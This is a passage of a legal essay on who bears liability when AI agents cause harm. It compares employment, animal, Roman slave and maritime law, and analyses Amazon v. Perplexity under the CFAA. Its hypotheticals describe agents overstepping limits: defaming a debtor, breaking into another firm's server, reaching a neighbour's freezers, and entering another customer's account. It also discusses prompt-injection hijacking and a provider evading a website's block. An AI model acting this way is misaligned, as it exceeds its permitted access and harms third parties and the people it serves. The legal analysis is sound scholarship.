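An employer can instruct a worker, watch him and dismiss him. Diamantis points out that a company that controls an algorithm can also change its code after an injury and switch the system off. A developer that runs its own agent has this much control. A travel company that rents a model has less, because it can restrict what its agent has access to but cannot retrain the model. The analogy with employment can still apply when companies share control, since English courts sometimes hold two employers liable for one worker. They did so in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), after a worker supervised by two firms caused a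 flood in a factory. Diamantis admits, though, that courts would need a lot of evidence to decide which companies had substantial control over an algorithm.

The argument from benefit is that whoever profits from an activity should also bear its costs. This argument is strong for an airline that saves on salaries by having an AI agent rebook its passengers, but weak for a man who asks an agent to cancel his late mother's subscriptions. He is not running a business and cannot pass the cost of an accident on to customers.

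The "deep pockets" argument, that employers should be liable because they can afford to pay, is weak. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), Lord Reed said that wealth alone is no ground for liability, and that employers insure themselves because they are liable, not the reverse. The argument looks stronger for AI agents than for employees, because an AI agent has no money at all. But this only explains why the victim would rather sue the employer, and doesn't show that the employer should be liable.

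The best reason to extend vicarious liability to AI agents is its effect on incentives. The threats that keep an employee careful, such as dismissal or a lawsuit, do not work on an AI agent, so the law has to put pressure on the people and companies behind it. Diamantis warns that current law encourages companies to manage risk by automating hastily.

Suppose a company's clerks cost it £100,000 a year and negligently cause £10,000 of damage, which the company has to pay for. An AI agent would cost £80,000 and cause £50,000 of damage, which the company would not have to pay for because nobody can trace it to a careless human. Switching would save the company £30,000 but raise the combined cost to the company and those harmed from £110,000 to £130,000.

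Lior adds that strict liability affects how much a company uses its agents as well as how carefully it uses them. A company liable only for negligence has no reason to count the accidents that happen despite reasonable care. But strict liability could also discourage companies from replacing clerks with AI agents even where the agents are safer, because an employer would have to pay for all the damage an agent did but does not pay for damage its clerks do without negligence. Comparing the agent's conduct with a competent clerk's would avoid this, though the comparison would be hard to make for mistakes that no human would make.

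### Personality by the back door

One objection is that the analogy treats an AI agent as a person, which even the analogy's supporters deny it is. Calling an agent negligent means finding that it broke a duty, and only a person can owe one. Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that legal status and attribution are separate questions, so courts can give legal effect to what an AI agent does without granting it legal personality. The law firm Jones Walker, summarising their argument, notes that courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

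The corporate example gives less support for attributing intent to an AI agent than it seems to. A corporation is a legal person, and the intent attributed to it normally comes from a human who had it. An AI agent is neither a legal person nor a human. The argument for vicarious liability is more convincing when only an act is at issue. A court can find that a delivery robot hit a cyclist without deciding that the robot owed her a duty. It could then ask whether the company would have been negligent if one of its employees had driven the same way.

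But if the company is liable for its own act, the robot may not need to be compared to an employee. The taskforce thinks that contract and negligence can deal with most cases, and Herbosch also doubts that AI needs special treatment in tort. Claimants can often argue that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

The analogy does matter when the company was careful. Suppose a cleaning company owned the household robot in the Law Commission's example, which injured an infant although everyone had taken reasonable care. If a court treated the robot like a human cleaner, the company would be liable if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. This would substantially extend strict liability. English judges are unlikely to do that on their own, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing vicarious liability since 2020. Diamantis is more hopeful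 about American judges, because they largely created respondeat superior. Legislators could also give AI systems legal personality, so that the system itself could be the wrongdoer, though that would raise much larger questions.

### What is a general-purpose agent's job?

Lior thinks that an AI agent cannot go on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving the principal's business to pursue one's own, because it exists only to serve its human principal. In her view, the principal is therefore responsible for everything it does. Her examples, from 2020, were a patrol robot and a hiring algorithm, each with one job. Today's AI agents can write letters, run programs and spend money during a single task.

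Suppose a builder tells an AI agent to get his unpaid invoices settled and gives it access to his email and computer. The agent writes to a debtor's customers and calls the debtor a fraud. If an employee had done this, a court would probably find it closely connected with collecting debts. The agent also breaks into another firm's server to use its processing power, because the builder's computer is too slow. This looks remote from the job if the job is what the prompt describes, but if the job is to use computers to get the invoices paid, the break-in is an improper way of doing it, and employers are often liable when employees do their jobs improperly.

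An instruction in the prompt to "do nothing illegal" might not protect the builder from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although his employer had expressly forbidden this. The company was still liable because he was doing its work, even though he did it badly.

The American test is also difficult to apply, because it depends on whether the employee meant to serve the employer. An AI agent that breaks into a server to finish its task is in some sense still pursuing the builder's purpose, so a court might never find a frolic. The hardest case is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them. A clerk who takes a bribe to send money to a stranger knows that he has stopped working for his employer, but an AI agent may treat the planted instructions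 as part of its job. If so, a company could be liable for a hijacked AI agent where it would not be liable for a bribed clerk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of treating the two alike.

### Helpers and duties that cannot be delegated

German law protects victims of employees' torts less than English or American law does, but liability depends less on whether the worker committed a wrong. The Civil Code has separate rules for contract and tort. Under section 278, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own. If a painter's assistant carelessly breaks the customer's vase, the painter is liable even if he proves that he chose a reliable assistant.

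Section 831 covers harm to strangers, such as a passer-by whom the assistant hits with a ladder. The painter is liable for damage the assistant unlawfully causes while doing the job, unless the painter proves that he chose and supervised the assistant with proper care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care. The passer-by does not have to prove that the assistant was at fault.

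Both sections are about human helpers, so a court could apply them to AI agents only by analogy. Section 278 would be hard to apply because it depends on the helper's fault, and software cannot be at fault. But the customer might not need it, since under section 280 a party that breaks a contractual duty has to pay damages unless it shows that it was not responsible for the breach. Section 831 fits better because the deployer would have to prove that it had chosen and supervised its agent properly, and it has the records to do so, while the victim usually has none. But this would only shift the burden of proof, so a careful deployer would still escape liability.

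Under English law, a person or organisation can sometimes be liable for careless work even if the worker committed no tort, because they owe a duty that they cannot delegate. They can hire someone else to do the work but remain responsible for whether it is done with care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the school authority owed her such a duty. These duties are rare but can also arise in prisons and care homes, according to *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026).

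The taskforce added this subject to the final version of its statement. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Mishcon de Reya reports that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that the trust could then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

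This is probably the closest thing in English law to vicarious liability for an AI system, but it may be narrower than it first appears. The Supreme Court's test in *Woodland* requires the outside contractor to have been negligent. If the developer carelessly trained the tool on mislabelled scans, the patient can rely on that. If the developer was careful as well, a court would have to decide whether the tool's own failure is enough. If it isn't, she has no claim against the trust on this basis.

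## Do the rules for animals, slaves and ships fit AI agents?

Vicarious liability leaves a gap when an AI agent does harm and the company behind it was careful. Lawyers had already faced a similar problem when cattle trampled crops, slaves made contracts and ships collided, often without any order from the owner, and the usual rules gave the victim no one to sue. The solutions were to hold the owner liable, to seize the animal, slave or ship, or to let the victim claim against a limited fund.

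Suppose an ice-cream maker puts an AI agent in charge of its cold store and gives it a $10,000 account to use for buying electricity and renting out spare shelves. One hot night the agent switches off the freezers to avoid a spike in power prices, misjudges how long the stock will stay frozen, and ruins $100,000 worth of fish. Nobody at the company was careless. The fish might belong to a neighbouring business, whose freezers the agent reached through the building's shared controls, or to a customer who had rented shelves from the agent.

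### Animals

At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for injuries it causes, even if he took every precaution. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a barking dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The English judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

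The owner of a tame animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, illustrates the difference between wild and tame animals with a farmer's pet that kills a neighbour's chickens. The farmer has to pay if the pet is a wolf, however gentle it has been, but if it is a Chihuahua, the neighbour may get nothing without proof that it had been violent before. Lawyers call this rule "one free bite", and many US states have abolished it for dogs by statute.

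Under a separate rule for cattle, if they stray onto someone else's land, their owner must pay for the damage, even without proof that the owner was at fault or that the cattle had a bad habit.

The reasons for these rules differ. Someone who keeps a bear exposes the neighbours to an unusual danger. Dogs are common and mostly harmless, so it seems fair to hold the owner liable only when he knows of a danger from his dog that other people don't know about. Cattle seldom hurt anyone, but they predictably wander off and eat crops, and their owner can fence them in.

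If a court treated the AI agent as a wild animal, the ice-cream maker would owe its neighbour the full $100,000. If the court treated it as a tame one, the neighbour would recover only if the company had reason to know the agent was prone to cutting the power recklessly, and it probably had no such reason before that night. Under the cattle rule, the company would have to pay because the agent strayed into freezers it had no right to touch.

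The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White discussed the animal rules as a possible model for software in their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. The Future of Life Institute suggests treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals and systems with a proven safety record like tame ones. A lawyer commenting on the 2026 intrusions by AI agents compared the models to a wild animal, an uncaged tiger.

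Lior objects that any such sorting would be arbitrary. Developers train every AI system for human purposes, so in one sense all are domesticated, but nobody can fully explain their decisions, so none is as predictable as a cow. She also thinks the choice of category hardly matters because both tend to lead to strict liability. But it does seem to matter for the first accident, when the neighbour's whole claim depends on it.

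A more serious difficulty is that people know an animal's dangers by its species, but an AI agent's model is a less reliable guide. A circus owner knows what a frightened elephant can do. An AI model may write rental agreements for a year without trouble and then run a freezer badly, because its behaviour depends on the task, the tools and the instructions. A court could instead classify agents by what they have access to, so that an agent that can cut off the power counts as dangerous whichever model it runs on. That would be workable, but it would be a rule about dangerous activities and wouldn't need the comparison with animals.

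The test of knowledge also changes when there are many copies. An owner whose dog bites someone learns about one dog, but a developer who receives a report that an agent has switched off somebody's freezers learns something about every copy in use. The ice-cream maker may never hear of the report. If the developer updates the model the following week, the report may no longer be much evidence of how any of the copies will behave.

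The cattle rule is probably the most useful of the three, because liability depends on whether the animal crossed a boundary, not on its temperament. But legislators have differed on whether cattle owners or farmers must keep the cattle off farmland. In parts of the American West, "open range" laws let cattle roam and left farmers to fence them out. Legislators face a similar choice with AI agents. They can require the deployer to keep its agent out of other people's systems, or leave the owners of those systems to block it.

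### Handing over the wrongdoer

Roman slaves were human beings, and the law that made them property wronged them. The comparison between slaves and machines is nonetheless old. *The Laws of Robots* (Pagallo, 2013) cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1950 called the automatic machine the equivalent of slave labour. *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (Andrew Katz, SCL, 2008) applied the Roman rules to software agents. The comparison interests these writers because a slave could make decisions that affected his master's legal position while having no rights himself. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) describes how Roman lawyers treated slaves sometimes as objects and sometimes as individuals.

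In Roman law, if a slave stole or damaged something, the victim sued the master, who could either pay the damages or hand over the slave, which was called noxal surrender. The jurist Gaius explained that it would be unjust for a master to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's wrongdoing. A master who had known of the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full. If a master sold the slave before the victim sued, the buyer became the defendant.

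Under this rule, the ice-cream maker could give its neighbour the agent instead of $100,000. It could also keep running an identical copy, so it would lose almost nothing by the surrender. A master who surrendered a slave lost that person's labour, and the victim gained it as compensation. The neighbour would gain only the software that had spoiled its fish. If the company rents the model from a developer, it may not have the right to hand it over.

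A court could require that the account go with the agent, but the neighbour would still be $90,000 short. Surrendering a copy could hurt a company that had trained its agent on trade secrets, but the size of that loss would depend on the secrets and be unrelated to the fish. The rule about sale works no better, because if a company sold fifty copies of its agent after the accident, a court would have to decide which buyer, if any, had acquired the liability.

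### The peculium

Originally, however, a Roman master was not bound by his slave's contracts, and nobody could sue the slave, so outsiders had little reason to trade with him. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe how the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually created six remedies against masters. The best known concerned the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master owned. A creditor could sue the master for the slave's debts up to the value of the fund, but the master could usually deduct what the slave owed him first.

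Pagallo proposes a "digital peculium", a fund for robots and software that make contracts. He thinks that treating these systems as tools exposes owners to ruin by decisions they never made, and that this risk could discourage people from using them. The fund would cap the owner's loss and assure the other party that there was money to cover the deal. His example is a robotic assistant, i-Jeeves, that plans a professor's lecture tour and books the flights and hotels. The professor would risk only the money in the assistant's fund, and perhaps the cost of compulsory insurance.

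For the customer whose fish spoiled, the cap would be $10,000, or $4,000 if the agent had already spent $6,000 on electricity. That may be acceptable if the customer knew about the limit, since it could have demanded a larger fund or stored less fish. Roman law required a warning from owners who wanted to forbid dealings with a slave who managed a shop. According to a passage Pagallo quotes from Justinian's *Digest*, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, the owner had to post a notice in front of the shop, in letters legible from the ground and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain washed the notice away, he was liable. An AI agent could show its limit to every customer before making a contract, which would be more reliable than a posted notice.

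But the cap might not protect the ice-cream maker. A Roman master who appointed a slave to run a shop or a ship was liable in full for any contract the slave made within that appointment. He was also liable in full for any contract he ordered the slave to make. The ice-cream maker appointed its agent to run the cold store and rent out the shelves, so the agent looks more like a shop manager than a slave trading on his own initiative, and the customer could claim all $100,000. Heine and Quintavalla stress that the peculium was one of several remedies. They suggest that an owner could be liable for the tasks it gives an AI system, while liability for anything else might shift to the producer or programmer.

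The cap is harder to justify to the neighbour, who never chose to deal with the agent and had no chance to ask about its account. Pagallo would extend the peculium to accidents caused by self-driving cars, with a fund and insurance large enough to cover the expected damage. The Roman peculium did not cover wrongs of this kind, which is why noxal surrender existed. Without a required minimum, a company could keep the fund small. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns that making a machine pay its own damages is "an empty formality" if it owns nothing.

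Recent proposals for AI agents use similar ideas. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that post cryptocurrency as security for damage they might do, with larger deposits for agents with poor reputations, but it recommends starting with the liability of the humans behind them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh see two options, tying each agent to a responsible human or making it a legal person with assets to pay court judgments.

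Lior doubts that the peculium adds anything to agency and company law. The ice-cream maker could already put its cold store into a subsidiary with $10,000 of capital, and judges know how to look behind a company set up to cheat creditors. She also thinks the public will reject any analogy with slavery, especially in the United States. Chesterman likewise considers long-discarded slave law a poor foundation for an argument. The incentives also differ, because many slaves could hope to buy their freedom with the peculium and so had a reason to look after it, whereas an AI agent gains nothing by protecting its balance.

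Chopra and White propose another way to protect the owner, without a fund. Pagallo reports that they distinguish three kinds of error in contracts made by software, and would usually place each loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Suppose the agent rents out a shelf for $1 a year. If the company typed in the wrong minimum price, this is a specification error, and the company should bear the loss. If the agent generalized wrongly from earlier deals, this is an induction error, and the business that designs and operates the agent should pay, even if someone else is using it. If the agent malfunctioned and the price was obviously absurd, the loss should often fall on the customer, who was in the best position to notice.

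This is more precise than the tool view, which would hold the user responsible for all three. It is also harder to apply now than in 2011. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Chopra and White had fairly predictable software in mind, such as a shopping website. When a language model offers a shelf for $1, even its developer may not be able to tell whether it malfunctioned or reasoned badly from its examples.

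### Suing the ship

Under maritime law, someone with a claim arising from a collision can sue the ship itself, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). A court officer arrests the ship in port. The owner can get it released by providing security, such as a bond. Otherwise, the court can sell it and pay the claimants from the proceeds. This helps claimants because the owner may be abroad or hard to identify, while the ship is valuable and has to come into port somewhere.

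In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom local law had required it to take on board. American courts later held that a shipowner was not personally liable for such a pilot's mistakes, so a ship could be liable when its owner was not. English judges have moved away from this idea, and in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998) the House of Lords treated the owner as the real defendant.

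Alexander and colleagues argue that even when the ship is the named defendant, nobody treats it as a person. The action gives the court power over property whose owners may be absent or unknown, and the judgment binds everyone with an interest in that property. The US government has sued 422 casks of wine and a batch of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness" in this way.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes the ship as a model for AI personhood. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and runs on open-source code written by contributors around the world. If the agent does harm and has no identifiable owner, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

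The neighbour with the spoiled fish would gain little from this. It could seize the $10,000 and the proceeds from auctioning a copy of the agent, but it already knows who owns the cold store and so has someone to sue. An action against the thing is more useful when the owner has vanished, though such an agent would also be harder to seize than a ship, because other copies of the software may be running in different countries. If the agent's money is in cryptocurrency, the court may need a key that nobody will hand over. In practice, it would have to order a hosting company or an exchange to act, and these are already legal persons.

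### The deodand

In England, an object or animal that caused someone's death was forfeit to the Crown, even if its owner was not at fault. It was called a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury decided which object or animal had caused the death and how much it was worth. The owner generally paid that sum to keep it, and the money was supposed to go to pious causes. Alexander and colleagues connect the practice to a medieval belief that harmful things sometimes contained evil spirits.

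Juries later used deodands to penalise owners they disapproved of. After a fatal railway accident near Reading in 1841, a jury imposed a deodand of £1,000 on the train. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and allowed the families of people killed by a wrongful act to sue for damages.

Nobody died in the cold store, so the ice-cream maker would forfeit nothing and the owner of the fish would receive nothing. If the freezers had held medicine and a patient had died, the state would take the agent or its value, and the patient's family would get nothing. The jury would also have to decide whether to value one copy of the agent, which might be worth a few dollars, or the model behind it, which might be worth billions.

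Forfeiture makes more sense for software if the authorities have every copy destroyed instead of taking one. The US Federal Trade Commission did something close to this in 2021, when a settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. An order like that can cost a developer its whole investment in a model and prevent further harm, but it would not compensate anyone for the harm already done.

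## Who accesses a computer when a user sends an AI agent to it?

The owner of straying cattle is liable because the cattle crossed a boundary. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US statute on unauthorized access to computers, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer, so a court has to decide who that person is. When a shopper tells an AI agent to buy something from an online shop, that person could be the shopper or the company that provides the agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, chose the shopper.

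### The elements of a claim

Congress wrote the CFAA as a criminal statute against hackers and later allowed their victims to sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a claimant must prove under the provision Amazon relied on. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

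A large website can usually prove the last two points. Any computer used in interstate commerce is "protected", which covers practically every web server. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion, and a few engineers working on that can cost $5,000 in a week. Most disputes are about access and authorization.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the CFAA when he looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose did not matter. He would have exceeded his authorization only by getting into files, folders or databases that were off limits to him. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that the Court also defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it.

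hiQ Labs copied public profiles from the networking site LinkedIn, which told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was probably not access "without authorization", since anyone could view the pages without a password.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was about password-protected accounts. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it went into their Facebook accounts and sent messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had no authorization after it received the letter, even though the users had consented. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban him even if the friend still wants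 him to have access.

Amazon had good reason to expect *Power Ventures* to govern its case against Perplexity, because Amazon customers' accounts are behind a password and Amazon had told Perplexity in writing to stay out of them.

### How Comet shopped at Amazon

Perplexity is an AI startup that makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an AI agent, the Assistant, which the user can switch on by clicking a tab. Suppose a shopper asks the Assistant to buy a kettle for under $40. Her browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to click a particular button. The Assistant clicks the button, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon from her computer, under her login.

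Perplexity's servers therefore choose the clicks without contacting Amazon. Amazon's expert conceded that the servers made no direct requests to Amazon, according to *Perplexity fights back*, PPC Land's account of Perplexity's appeal brief.

This looked to Amazon like an ordinary customer using an ordinary browser. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have revealed the Assistant. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to get around it. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter at the end of October and sued in November.

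In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. She found that Perplexity had probably accessed customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, although she thought the question was close. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal, so it never took effect.

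At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On August 4, 2026, the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Judge Milan Smith first found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers directly, because only the user's browser communicated with them.

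He then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, so in his reading it "contemplates access by a person". The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it cannot access a computer in the statutory sense. Both the user and Perplexity could, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access by Perplexity.

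His choice of the user over Perplexity is hard to defend. Even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be the shopper's or Perplexity's. The shopper chooses the kettle and the price limit, but Perplexity's servers determine every click. UNCITRAL's phrase "the person who uses the system" could also mean either of them. The judges admitted there was almost no case law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, and they relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though nobody was prosecuting Perplexity, because the same words define the crime and the civil claim.

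The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had mostly discussed authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the court assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the Assistant does more than this, but Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's either.

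*Power Ventures* is therefore still good law. If a provider itself accesses a website, the website's refusal overrides the user's consent. The judges in *Amazon* did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal was effective, because they found that Perplexity itself had not accessed the website.

Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. The act defines access more broadly than the federal statute does, and includes causing input to a computer. The judges still held that the state claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, since the user was the person who accessed Amazon or caused the access.

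This part of the ruling is less convincing, because more than one person can cause the same event, and Perplexity's instructions seem to be a cause of each click. The judges could more easily have said that the user's permission, or the statute's focus on hacking and tampering, was enough to protect Perplexity.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade them either. They thought that users who disliked shopping through the Assistant would blame the Assistant, and that Amazon had offered only limited evidence of a security risk. They also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

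Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor", welcomed the result, but he stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that it is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Their finding concerned what Amazon was likely to prove, and they sent the case back to the district court.

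### Changing the facts

Many AI agents use a browser on the provider's servers. If the shopper used one of these, the request for the kettle page would come from the provider's computer, and the main reason for siding with Perplexity would no longer apply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use. But the browser's location would make little difference to Amazon, because the same model would make the same clicks under the same login.

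The location of the computer does not by itself determine who accesses a website. Someone who rents a cloud server and runs an ordinary browser on it is surely the one accessing the websites, even though the requests come from the hosting company's machine. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman mentions a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded television programmes on its servers. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, a user might access Amazon through a provider's server. However, a Cablevision customer picked the programme, whereas a shopper who asks an agent for a kettle does not pick the pages it opens.

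An earlier Perplexity service, Buy with Pro, is an easier case. Amazon (2025) complained in its cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity had used the service to place customers' orders through accounts Perplexity managed. It would be hard to say that the customer accessed Amazon when Perplexity controlled both the software and the account.

Suppose the shopper asks the Assistant only to compare prices, but it finds a flaw in the website and gets into another customer's account. Perplexity argued in the Ninth Circuit that any intent to enter protected pages, such as the checkout, belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. Here the shopper gave no such direction. Even if she is still the person who accesses the account, she does not do so intentionally, and Perplexity does not access it at all if its instructions do not count as access. Possibly nobody has violated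 the statute, even though the other customer's account is clearly off limits under *Van Buren*.

A court could avoid this result by treating the user as accessing only what she asked for, and the provider as accessing the rest. The ruling does not prevent this, since the judges said only that screenshots and instructions are not access "by themselves". The claimant would still have to prove that the provider intended the access, and the provider's staff may not have known about it. This problem is more serious when an agent breaks into a system that no user asked it to visit.

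In its request for a rehearing, Amazon raised the possibility that a user never knew Perplexity's Assistant had visited its store. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes Amazon's example, in which a user tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, enters the user's stored login details and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argued that this user never chose to visit its store, so the decisions and actions were all Perplexity's.

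Most people would say that a human assistant sent to buy paper towels had entered the shop, but that does not show that Perplexity entered it when the user sent its software. A court could reasonably find that the user intended to access whichever shop the software picked, because she asked for a purchase, knew that it would have to come from some shop and had stored her Amazon login in the browser. Intent would be much harder to find if she had told the agent to keep her cupboards full and, months later, it had opened an account at a shop she had never heard of. In the cruise control cases, the driver was responsible for the speed because he had delegated control of it, but speeding required no intent.

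On September 10 the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal leaves the August ruling in place but does not mean the court would reject Amazon's argument about the paper towels in a case with those facts.

### What is left for Amazon, and what users risk

The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access Amazon's servers. But the judges themselves treated the user as the one who accesses the servers, so Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring computer misuse claims against Perplexity's users.

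The ordinary shopper is probably safe under the CFAA. She is entitled to use her own account, and *Van Buren* suggests that breaking a rule about how to use it differs from entering an area that is off limits. She would be at greater risk if Amazon closed her account and told her to stay away, and she then had the agent open another. The $5,000 threshold would protect her from most civil suits, but the basic criminal offence has none.

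Contract law is a more realistic risk. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. If those terms forbid unauthorized AI agents, a shopper who uses one breaks her contract, and Amazon could close her account. Amazon is unlikely to sue her, because the damages would be tiny and suing customers is bad for business.

Amazon would rather have a claim against the provider. Such a claim can succeed. In hiQ, LinkedIn lost on the CFAA but won on its contract. Ropes & Gray report that the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts. The case ended in a consent judgment, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

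A provider that has never agreed to Amazon's terms cannot break them. Amazon might instead claim tortious interference with contract, meaning that the provider wrongfully induced customers to break their agreements with Amazon. Wilson Sonsini lists this among the theories the ruling leaves open, along with trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property.

Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and also accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they did, the ruling would lose its factual basis, and *Power Ventures* would again be the closest precedent.

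The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

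### Should the website decide?

Amazon's best argument is about security. Unlike a shopper, Amazon sees traffic from millions of accounts and has to deal with the consequences if an agent misbehaves in many of them at once. In its rehearing petition, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences". It also said in its cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. A user who accepts that risk also imposes some of it on Amazon, for example when a thief buys goods with a stolen login.

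Amazon also compares AI agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news organisations, likewise told the Ninth Circuit that its members need to control access to their content to survive financially. It also argued that Perplexity itself accesses the websites.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Perplexity with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others. EFF later called the ruling legally and technically correct, because users operate the Assistant. This argument is strongest for software that runs on the user's own computer. People already use browser extensions to block adverts and software to read pages aloud, and few would accept that a shop could make either unlawful by sending its maker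 a letter.

Amazon is relying on a criminal statute, so if a provider commits unauthorized access whenever it ignores a website's refusal, a private company can decide what counts as a federal crime. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that this would deter journalism and research. For example, a reporter might study prices on a shopping site with software that volunteers run in their own accounts, and the shop would have an incentive to forbid it.

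Perplexity says Amazon is really worried that its customers will see fewer adverts, which Amazon disputes. A court applying the CFAA would not have to decide who is right. Under *Power Ventures*, a website can refuse access for any reason, so Amazon could use the statute to protect its advertising as easily as its customers' accounts. The August ruling has the opposite fault, because it gives Amazon no claim under the statute, even against a reckless provider, as long as the agent runs in the user's browser.

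If AI agents identified themselves, Amazon could block them without going to court, so it might not need the statute. It could still block an agent for showing customers too few adverts.

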